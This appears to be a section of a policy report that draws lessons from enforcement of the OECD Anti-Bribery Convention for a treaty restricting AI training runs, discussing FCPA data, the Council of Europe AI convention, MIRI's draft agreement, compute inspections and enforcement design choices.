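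**Publicity.** Suppose instead that there are no American prosecutions, but a government that does not enforce receives a critical review, which costs it the equivalent of €6 million in embarrassment and extra checks on its exporters. If Y enforces, X then gets 5 by enforcing and 2 by not enforcing. If Y does not enforce, X gets −1 by enforcing and −2 by not enforcing, so X does better to enforce in both cases. X also learns from reviews what Y is doing, which matters whenever X is willing to enforce only if Y does too.

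The €6 million is the weak point, because it depends on whether a government cares about its image. Drago Kos conceded this as chair of the Working Group. *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky, 2017) quotes him as saying that members are sovereign and that little may happen "if countries decide they're not much interested in their image".

The model's main fault is that it treats a state as a single decision-maker weighing gains against losses. German prosecutors, for example, must normally charge individuals when they have the evidence, and are not supposed to make this calculation. The model works better for governments than for prosecutors whom governments cannot easily stop.

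### Whether American cases made other states act

For twenty years, the United States behaved much as the model predicts. No other large exporter had a law like the FCPA from 1977 to 1996, and Brewster counts 40 FCPA cases in that period. The ten largest fines averaged less than $10 million. From 1997 to 2016 there were 428 cases, and the ten largest penalties averaged $484 million.

Brewster attributes the change to the Convention. American officials had held back because enforcement put American exporters at a disadvantage and would have turned business against the law. Once the other exporting countries had agreed to prohibit foreign bribery, prosecutors could pursue both American companies and their foreign rivals, which Brewster calls an "international-competition neutral" strategy. Foreign governments stopped obstructing American cases against their companies and began to supply evidence.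 By the end of 2016, foreign companies had received seven of the ten largest penalties.

The Convention's timing only partly matches the rise in US enforcement. The government had more than 75 investigations open in 1998, but actions against companies rose sharply only after 2004. The Convention probably made heavy enforcement politically possible, while the accounting reforms of 2002 and the new settlement agreements made it practical. Brewster also partly credits the accounting reforms.

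Enforcement may also have been less neutral than Brewster suggests. Cohen and Li (2023), in *The Political Economy of Anti-Bribery Enforcement*, compared foreign and American companies located in the same US states around the dates of Senate elections. The probability of an FCPA action against the foreign companies rose by more than 200 percent before an election, with no corresponding rise for American companies with equally global businesses. The increase was larger where the foreign companies competed more with local ones. These findings fit the model well, since a state gains most when it punishes its exporters' rivals.

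Kaczmarek and Newman (2011), in *The Long Arm of the Law*, tested whether American cases lead other governments to enforce their own laws, using data from 1998 to 2008 on the OECD countries that first signed the Convention. They estimated that a country was about twenty times more likely to bring its first foreign bribery case if American authorities had already acted against one of its companies.

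American prosecutions may prompt other countries to enforce their own foreign bribery laws. Germany and Britain, for example, both completed their first cases after American authorities had begun to pursue Daimler and BAE. An American case may warn other companies from the same country and help local prosecutors argue for money and staff. It could also embarrass the government enough to help the opposition.

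Germany and Britain, however, are large exporters whose companies do a lot of business in corrupt countries. Both countries were therefore likely to attract American prosecutors and to find cases of their own, even if American and home-state enforcement had no effect on each other. Acorn and Allen therefore repeated the study with ten more years of data, using the OECD as the source instead of Transparency International. American cases still made a first home-state case more likely, but the effect was 80 to 85 percent smaller than in the original study.

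They then looked at whether countries kept enforcing. If an American case changes a government's habits, a second and third home-state case should follow more quickly too. They found no effect distinguishable from zero. Finally, they added a measure of exposure, based on the value of each country's exports to places in the lower half of an international corruption index. Exposure predicted the first home-state case, and once they accounted for it, American cases no longer did.

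Acorn and Allen's results are the more reliable of the two because they draw on more data and deal better with the problem of Germany and Britain. But their measure records only whether a country completed a case in a given year. France convicted a few small defendants before 2012 and took €250 million from Société Générale in 2018, and the measure counts those years equally. The data also end before the Airbus settlement. American pressure seems to have changed the size of French cases and the way prosecutors settled them, but the study cannot detect either change.

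Exposure can explain why Iceland has imposed no sanctions, and probably why many other small exporters haven't either. It does less to explain why Japan left so many known allegations uninvestigated.

### What companies did in Vietnam

Counting cases cannot show whether home-state enforcement reduces bribery. Surveying companies is also difficult, because a company that fears prosecution at home has more reason to lie. To avoid this problem, Jensen and Malesky ran a list experiment each year from 2010 to 2016 in a large business survey in Vietnam.

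In a list experiment, researchers show one group of managers a list of harmless activities and another group the same list with a bribe added. The managers say how many items apply to their company, but not which ones. If the first group averages 1.50 items and the second 1.75, about a quarter of the companies must have paid the bribe, though no individual manager has admitted to paying it.

About 25 percent of foreign companies had paid "informal fees" when they registered, and 19 percent had paid kickbacks on government contracts. Jensen and Malesky compared companies from parties to the convention (mostly Japanese and South Korean) with companies from elsewhere (mostly Taiwanese and Singaporean), before and after the Phase 3 reviews began in 2010. Before 2010, companies from the parties were slightly more likely to bribe. Afterwards, the share of them that paid bribes to register fell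 by nearly twenty percentage points, while bribery by the others rose. The results for government contracts were too unclear to support a conclusion.

Almost all of the fall in bribery came from companies whose home states actively enforced the law. At the time, these were mainly American, British, German and Swiss companies. Companies from parties with weak enforcement bribed about as much as before, while companies from outside the Convention bribed more. Jensen and Malesky conjecture that the companies from parties with weak enforcement didn't bribe more because they feared for their reputations.

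The finding suggests that companies respond to their own governments' prosecutors, and that membership of the Convention alone has much less effect. But most of the companies from countries in the Convention were Japanese or South Korean, so the result depends on a fairly small number of companies. American prosecutions may also explain part of the result, because cases worldwide peaked in 2011, with the United States well ahead of every other country, according to Mondaq's *Foreign Bribery Report Issued by OECD*.

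### Ranking the causes

The national cases allow a rougher test. The table shows what changed in each country, what stayed the same, and what happened to enforcement.

| Country and period | What changed | What stayed the same | Enforcement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States after 1997 | Other exporters accepted the same rule; later, new accounting rules and settlements | The basic ban on foreign bribery | From 40 cases in twenty years to 428 |
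| United States in 2025 | The president's policy; staff numbers | The statute | From 24 actions a year to 8 |
| Britain after 2010 | A new corporate offence and settlements | The prosecuting agency | Large penalties, then several years without a success |
| France after 2012 | A specialised prosecutor, settlements, American fines on French companies | The rule on whose acts bind a company | From a few small convictions to very large settlements |
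| Slovak Republic after 2012 | A corporate liability law, then weaker institutions | No foreign bribery cases on record | Still none |
| Japan after 2024 | Longer limitation period, higher fines, wider jurisdiction | The prosecution service | Too early to tell |

**Political will** best explains these cases. The United States is the clearest example, because its law has banned foreign bribery since 1977 while enforcement has gone from negligible to very heavy and back to light. No change in legal tools or in the amount of bribery can explain the drop in 2025. Attributing weak enforcement to a lack of political will requires separate evidence of what officials wanted, because a lack of cases is not enough to show it. In the United States, that evidence is a presidential order. In Japan, a ministry did not act on allegations for years, and French authorities described cases as "unknown" even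 though their own delegates had them on a list.

A prime minister's wishes matter less where someone else makes the decision. Trudeau, for example, could not get SNC-Lavalin the settlement it wanted. Governments seem to control enforcement mainly through funding, appointments and the priorities they ask prosecutors to follow.

**Legal tools** are the next factor, and they are close to a requirement for large cases against companies. The most important is the ability to settle. Nearly all joint cases end in settlements, and the OECD's *How countries are joining forces to tackle cross-border corruption* (2026) advises every government to have at least one settlement procedure that works for complex cases. The high rate of acquittals outside Germany and the United States also suggests that many prosecutors are working with laws that make foreign bribery hard to prove. But the Slovak Republic's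 experience shows that a good law does not produce cases by itself.

**Foreign pressure** explains the size of French settlements and much of the reform of British and Japanese law. It explains lasting enforcement less well, as Acorn and Allen's results would lead one to expect. It also reaches only companies that American prosecutors can charge. Belga News Agency's *OECD: Belgium must strengthen fight against foreign bribery* reports that many companies in Belgium take measures against corruption only when foreign regulators press them. Belgium has convicted five individuals and no companies since 2013.

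Detection is weak everywhere, but it does not distinguish strong enforcers from weak ones very well. Authorities in most countries rely on companies to report themselves, on whistleblowers and on one another. Companies report themselves when they expect to be found out and punished severely otherwise, so detection improves after enforcement does. France could have opened more cases without detecting more bribes, since by 2021 it had 85 known allegations that it had not investigated.

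**Resources** are the least important explanation among rich countries, because wealthy governments choose how many investigators to employ. Investigators are nearly always short of staff, and Belgium's anti-corruption agencies lack both money and people. But Germany has investigated far more cases than Japan, which has an economy of roughly similar size, and Finland, with a much smaller economy than either, concluded cases almost every year for a time. A lack of money is probably a more serious obstacle for parties such as Peru, where prosecutors must also handle a lot of corruption at home.

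The American retreat will test this ranking. If foreign pressure kept other states enforcing their laws, their enforcement should decline over the next several years as investigations that began under that pressure end. It should hold up if they have built institutions that their own governments support. Miller & Chevalier found that the 2025 cases outside the United States came mostly from countries that already had a record of bringing them. The signals were mixed, and one year is limited evidence when cases take so long. Some pressure may also come from inside the United States, where California's attorney general has signalled plans to pursue international corruption cases, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

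## What the record implies for a treaty on AI developers

If enforcement depends mostly on whether a home government wants it, a treaty obliging states to police their AI developers' conduct abroad would have the same weakness as the Anti-Bribery Convention. No such treaty exists yet. The published drafts of AI treaties take their precedents mainly from arms control, so any lessons from the bribery record have to be inferred.

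### What exists in late 2026

The first binding treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) lists 21 signatures, including those of the United States, Canada and Japan. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members, according to Alain Berset, the organisation's secretary general. The European Union, which is not a member, ratified it in May 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* showed no other ratification by the end of June.

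The Council of Europe's treaty is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to its *Explanatory Report* (2024), it does not expressly regulate the economic side of AI. It also leaves out most research on systems that are not yet available for use, so it would rarely apply to a training run, the computation that produces a model. Each party decides how to deal with private companies. The EU has declared that it will apply its AI Act to companies that sell, supply or use AI in the EU. That covers an American developer with European customers, but not a European developer's work in Asia.

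A Conference of the Parties will follow up on the Council of Europe's AI treaty, according to European Sources Online's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Each party must also set up independent domestic oversight, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains. The treaty does not provide for visits by examiners from other parties.

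The Hiroshima reporting framework is one of the OECD's voluntary AI instruments for companies, and it draws on the organisation's more general AI Principles. Developers answer questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD (2026) reported that more than 50 organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, had pledged to use version 2.0 when it came out in May 2026. The Secretariat checks that a company has answered every question and that its links work, but it "will not assess or verify the substance", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A company can lose its listing if its answers turn out to be false. Under the Anti-Bribery Convention, by contrast, governments have to defend their bribery statistics in front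 of examiners.

The other instrument is the OECD's six-step guidance on due diligence, which runs from adopting a policy to providing a remedy for harm. AusNCP, the Australian office that promotes the OECD's standards for multinationals, says in its notice *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the guidance is meant to help companies that operate in several countries. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, was disappointed that the guidance does not identify many of the risks AI poses to people and the environment.

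Some American states have binding laws on AI developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, these developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the same paper. To meet objections, the bill's sponsors dropped independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The maximum penalty per violation is therefore at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January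 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. A developer may have to report on a model it trained abroad, but neither law bans any training run.

Proposals for a treaty go much further. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. MIRI believes that anyone who builds a superhuman AI with present methods will most likely cause a catastrophe (*Summary*, 2026), though many experts think the danger is much smaller.

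*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than some well-known 2025 models needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need advance written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The two countries would lead the coalition that runs the agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

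| Instrument | Status | Outside review | Conduct abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Not in force | Follow-up by a conference of the parties | Each party decides; the EU covers AI sold or used in the EU |
| Hiroshima framework | Voluntary | A check that reports are complete | Whatever the company reports |
| OECD due diligence guidance | Voluntary | None in the guidance itself | Covers multinationals' operations, without legal force |
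| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Law in two US states | State authorities | Reporting duties, no ban |
| MIRI draft | Proposal | Inspectors on site | Each state must stop entities "within its jurisdiction" |

None of these has peer review like the Working Group's, and none of those in force requires a state to prosecute a developer for conduct in another country.

### A forbidden training run, step by step

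Suppose a treaty copied the structure of the Anti-Bribery Convention. Each party would have to make it a crime for developers based in its territory to carry out a training run above 10²⁴ operations anywhere in the world. A developer in state A wants to train a model that needs five times that limit. Its subsidiary in state B, which is also a party, rents a data centre with computing power equal to 5,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, the run takes about 12 days. The subsidiary records the run as weather modelling and sends the finished model to headquarters.

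Exceeding a computation limit is easier to define as an offence than bribery, because a court can count operations and doesn't have to infer what a payment was for, but the limit goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third every year. Two years after the limit was set, a legal run just under it could produce a model that would originally have needed nine times as much computation. The parties to the Anti-Bribery Convention have never amended it, and an AI treaty that was equally hard to change would allow more capable models every year.

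Headquarters then denies having authorised the run. Under a rule like Article 2, A's law would determine whether the parent is liable, and a narrow law could let it escape liability, as Safran did in France. An offence of failing to prevent a forbidden run, modelled on section 7 of Britain's Bribery Act, would make escape much harder. Prosecutors would also have better evidence than in the railway case. Dividends look the same whether or not a bribe helped to earn them, but the parent would struggle to explain why the model was on its servers. A careful developer might therefore hire an independent contractor in B and license the model later.

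A can easily claim jurisdiction if an engineer there started the run remotely. If everyone involved was a citizen of B working in B, A might be unable to prosecute. Japan had this problem before 2024 when a company's foreign staff paid a bribe abroad. Under the MIRI draft, B is clearly responsible because the chips are there, but it is less clear whether a foreign subsidiary is "within" A's jurisdiction. The draft forbids states to fund, host or supervise banned research, so that a company cannot escape the ban by dividing the work between countries, but it has no matching list for banned training runs.

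Most of the evidence, including the chip logs, electricity records and staff, is in B. B may be reluctant to help if it values the investment. A court there could also exclude the evidence years later, as a Brazilian judge did with Odebrecht's files. Drawing on the accounting rule in Article 8, A could partly solve this by requiring the parent to keep a register at home of all the computing power its group buys or rents anywhere. The "weather modelling" entry would then be an offence that A could prove with much less help from B.

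By this stage A's government knows about the model and may want to use it. In the BAE case, British ministers wanted to protect an export contract and an intelligence relationship. In A's case, the illegally developed model could be useful to the armed forces, and officials could argue that a rival state will soon have something similar. A clause like Article 5 would forbid prosecutors to consider the national economic interest, but the government would cite national security, as Britain did.

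Peer reviewers might not reach A for several years. A would report that it had no cases, and the reviewers would have to find out whether there had been anything to prosecute. Even if they discovered the run and criticised A severely, none of the Working Group's measures would require anyone to delete the model.

### Where the comparison holds

Governments hesitate to prosecute bribery because a state that acts alone puts its own companies at a disadvantage, and they would hesitate to enforce an AI treaty for the same reason. A bribery treaty does some good even if only half its parties enforce it, because fewer companies then offer bribes. But a treaty meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model can fail because of a single developer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An American-Chinese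 pause without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

Most frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, are in the United States and China, so enforcement by those two governments could cover most of the industry. By contrast, the United States and Germany have imposed most of the criminal sanctions for foreign bribery but account for only a quarter of the exports of the convention's parties.

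But if either government changed its policy, the treaty would lose much of its effect. Bonucci and Maia Daniel write that the bribery system depended for 25 years on an unstated assumption that one party would lead. When the United States cut back enforcement in 2025, British, French and Swiss prosecutors could at least continue their own cases. Those countries would be poor substitutes under an AI treaty because few frontier developers are based there.

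**Detection** should be easier for AI than for bribery, at least for the largest projects, because a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips is a large building that uses a great deal of electricity, while a bribe can pass through one agent's bank account. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000 chips, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The 5,000 chips in the example fall in the uncertain range. Even after finding a site, inspectors have to distinguish a forbidden training run from the ordinary use of existing models.

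Inspectors would also have few people to watch. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, and probably only hundreds of them are critical to the most advanced work. Inspectors could interview a good share of them, which would be impossible with the employees of all the world's exporters.

**Other states' power to act** may be greater too, though it depends less on prosecutors. The United States could charge foreign companies with bribery because they had American stock listings or used American banks. AI developers depend on a narrow supply chain, which gives other states a different way to act against them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce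 them. The Netherlands could therefore put pressure on a foreign developer even with no frontier developer of its own. Such pressure would work less well against China, which is building its own supply chain, and it would not affect chips a developer already has.

Punishing offenders afterwards suits bribery better than it suits the most dangerous AI. A court can confiscate the profit from a corrupt contract and add a fine, which may deter other companies. It can also fine a developer whose model helped criminals break into a bank. But a fine would be useless after harm on the scale MIRI fears, so a treaty would have to stop dangerous training runs before they started. That requires permits and inspectors, which the Anti-Bribery Convention does not have.

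The Working Group's timetable would also be far too slow for AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks the model can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. A bribery review has its main follow-up within 24 months. If the trend continued for that long, the time horizon would become about 100 times as long.

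ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although the horizons were much less certain. A 10 percent error in either direction in the 3.6-month estimate would put the two-year increase between 67-fold and 170-fold. Danger may not grow in proportion to the length of tasks a model can do, and the trend may not last. Still, reviewers who returned after two years would find models very different from those they had assessed.

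### Design choices and what they cost

Under consensus minus one, a state cannot veto the Working Group's criticism of it, but the rule would work badly in a small council. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, and both must agree to every challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at short notice. Either can therefore block an inspection of its own data centres, but if the inspected state lost its vote, its main rival would decide alone.

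An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, has a 15-member council approve inspections by majority vote. This removes the veto but could let states without frontier developers send inspectors into American and Chinese data centres. Neither government is likely to welcome such inspections, and China has not joined even the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, whose examiners mostly ask questions.

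An AI treaty needs independent data because a government that does not enforce the treaty is an unreliable source on its own enforcement. The MIRI draft would require every state to register its larger groups of chips and update the register at least every 90 days. It would also offer asylum to whistleblowers, which could matter more than any inspection if the violation takes place inside a military site.

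The drawback is that inspectors would learn valuable secrets. In autumn 2026 METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, an American developer. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access and let it publish its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

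A treaty could use similar terms, so that the parties would at least know what information they lacked. Peer review in the strict sense would be harder, because an examiner from another country who studies a training run may learn how to build the model, while one who studies a bribery case mostly learns embarrassing facts. Neutral technical staff would reduce that risk, but governments would then have to trust conclusions they could not check.

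Under the MIRI draft, a state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours, explain itself within five days, and open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision. Even these deadlines could use up more than half of a 12-day training run. They also leave little time to check whether a tip is reliable, and a rival could use false alarms to disrupt legitimate work. That may be one reason to keep the draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country.

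Unlike the bribery reviews, the draft also has a default: if inspectors cannot tell whether chips are doing something forbidden, the owner must switch them off. Delay therefore hurts the developer, whereas it usually helps the suspect in a bribery investigation. But hospitals and businesses that use the same data centre for permitted work would lose service too.

An AI treaty should have a clause like Article 5 that forbids prosecutors to consider economic interests or the developer's identity. The clause should also address national security explicitly, because governments will rely on it. It could allow a state to stop a case on security grounds only if no lesser step would avert a grave and imminent danger, the test that the campaigners proposed in the BAE case. It should also say that falling behind another country in AI is not such a danger, because otherwise every government could use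 the exception all the time.

Someone outside the government would have to see the secret evidence, perhaps a small panel of judges that all parties had accepted in advance. Some states would refuse to sign on those terms. Others might sign and then give different reasons for the same decisions.

**Concurrent jurisdiction.** The treaty could let the developer's home state, the state with the data centre and any state whose chips or software the developer used illegally all bring charges. The case could then continue even if one government changed its policy. The French experience suggests that a home state may also act sooner if it expects another state to take the case and collect the fines.

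However, a state may use its power to prosecute foreign companies against its competitors. Cohen and Li found that American bribery cases against foreign companies became more likely before Senate elections, and the temptation would be stronger with AI. Several prosecutors would also need access to the same secrets. And as Bonucci and Maia Daniel point out, nobody yet knows how co-ordinated settlements will work without a single authority to lead them. A treaty should therefore specify which state prosecutes first and how one state's penalty counts in another.

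The most useful sanction beyond publicity would probably be to restrict a state's supply of new chips until it acted against the offending developer. This would be quicker than a fine and would affect what the developer needs most. But it would also punish other companies in the same country, encourage the state to build its own chip industry, and work poorly against the states that control the chip supply.

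The MIRI draft allows the council to call for sanctions or require a state to give up hardware. As a last resort, states could sabotage or bomb a data centre, and the other parties would agree not to treat a measured attack as aggression. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise if the data centre is its own. An attack based on poor intelligence could start a war over a training run that never took place.

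### The case for not relying on home states

The Anti-Bribery Convention relies on home states largely because the state where the bribe is paid often cannot be trusted to prosecute, since its own officials took the money. That reason does not apply to AI. A state that hosts a foreign company's data centre may want the jobs and taxes, but it is not usually complicit in the company's violations. It also controls the building and the electricity, so it can stop a training run in progress, which the company's home state may be unable to do.

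A treaty could therefore put the main duty on the state where the chips are. International inspectors would have to approve large computing runs in advance, and chip makers would supply only sites that the inspectors supervised. The developer's nationality would hardly matter, and a parent company could not escape the rules by using a subsidiary or a contractor, because the inspectors would look at the computation rather than the company's ownership. The treaty would also not depend on a government's willingness to prosecute one of its most valuable companies, which is where enforcement of the Anti-Bribery Convention has been weakest.

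The MIRI draft comes close to this. It would give states 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor their use.

There are good arguments against moving the duty to enforce entirely from the home state to the host state. The United States and China are home to most frontier developers and also have many of the largest data centres, so the duty would often stay with the same government. Inspectors would help only if that government let them in. They would also miss some important research, because a few researchers can find a more efficient training method without using a large data centre. Each such discovery lets developers do more with a small group of chips that nobody monitors.

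An inspector can stop a training run in one country, but cannot search the developer's headquarters abroad or put the manager who ordered the run on trial. If the developer's home country does nothing, the developer can try again in another country. For that reason even the MIRI draft has every state set up an agency to keep in touch with its researchers and penalise banned work.
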